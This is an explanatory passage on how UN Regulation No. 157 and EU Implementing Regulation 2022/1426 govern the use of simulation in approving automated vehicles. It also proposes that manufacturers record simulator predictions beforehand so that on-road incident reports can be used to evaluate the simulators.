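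### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, already requires part of this. It lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to create on a test track or public road. But they must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and that its results correlate with physical tests.

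The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, has a more detailed procedure for judging whether virtual tests are credible. Manufacturers must document the data they used to validate their simulation tools and show that the data cover the intended use. The approval authority can also test the tools itself, and can ask for tests to be repeated if virtual results do not reproduce physical ones well enough.

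It is right to ask whether a simulator is accurate in the scenario being tested, because accuracy in normal traffic doesn't show that it models an unusual crash correctly. But manufacturers most want simulation for situations they cannot safely stage, which are also the ones with the fewest physical tests for comparison. They therefore have to extrapolate to some extent from the cases they can stage, and the quality of that extrapolation depends on how closely those cases resemble the dangerous ones.

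The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events once their vehicles are on the road. These reports can reveal dangers that every simulator missed. They would be more useful for evaluating the simulators if manufacturers also had to save predictions beforehand, because an accident report alone does not show whether the simulator predicted a safe outcome, predicted a crash, or never covered the situation.
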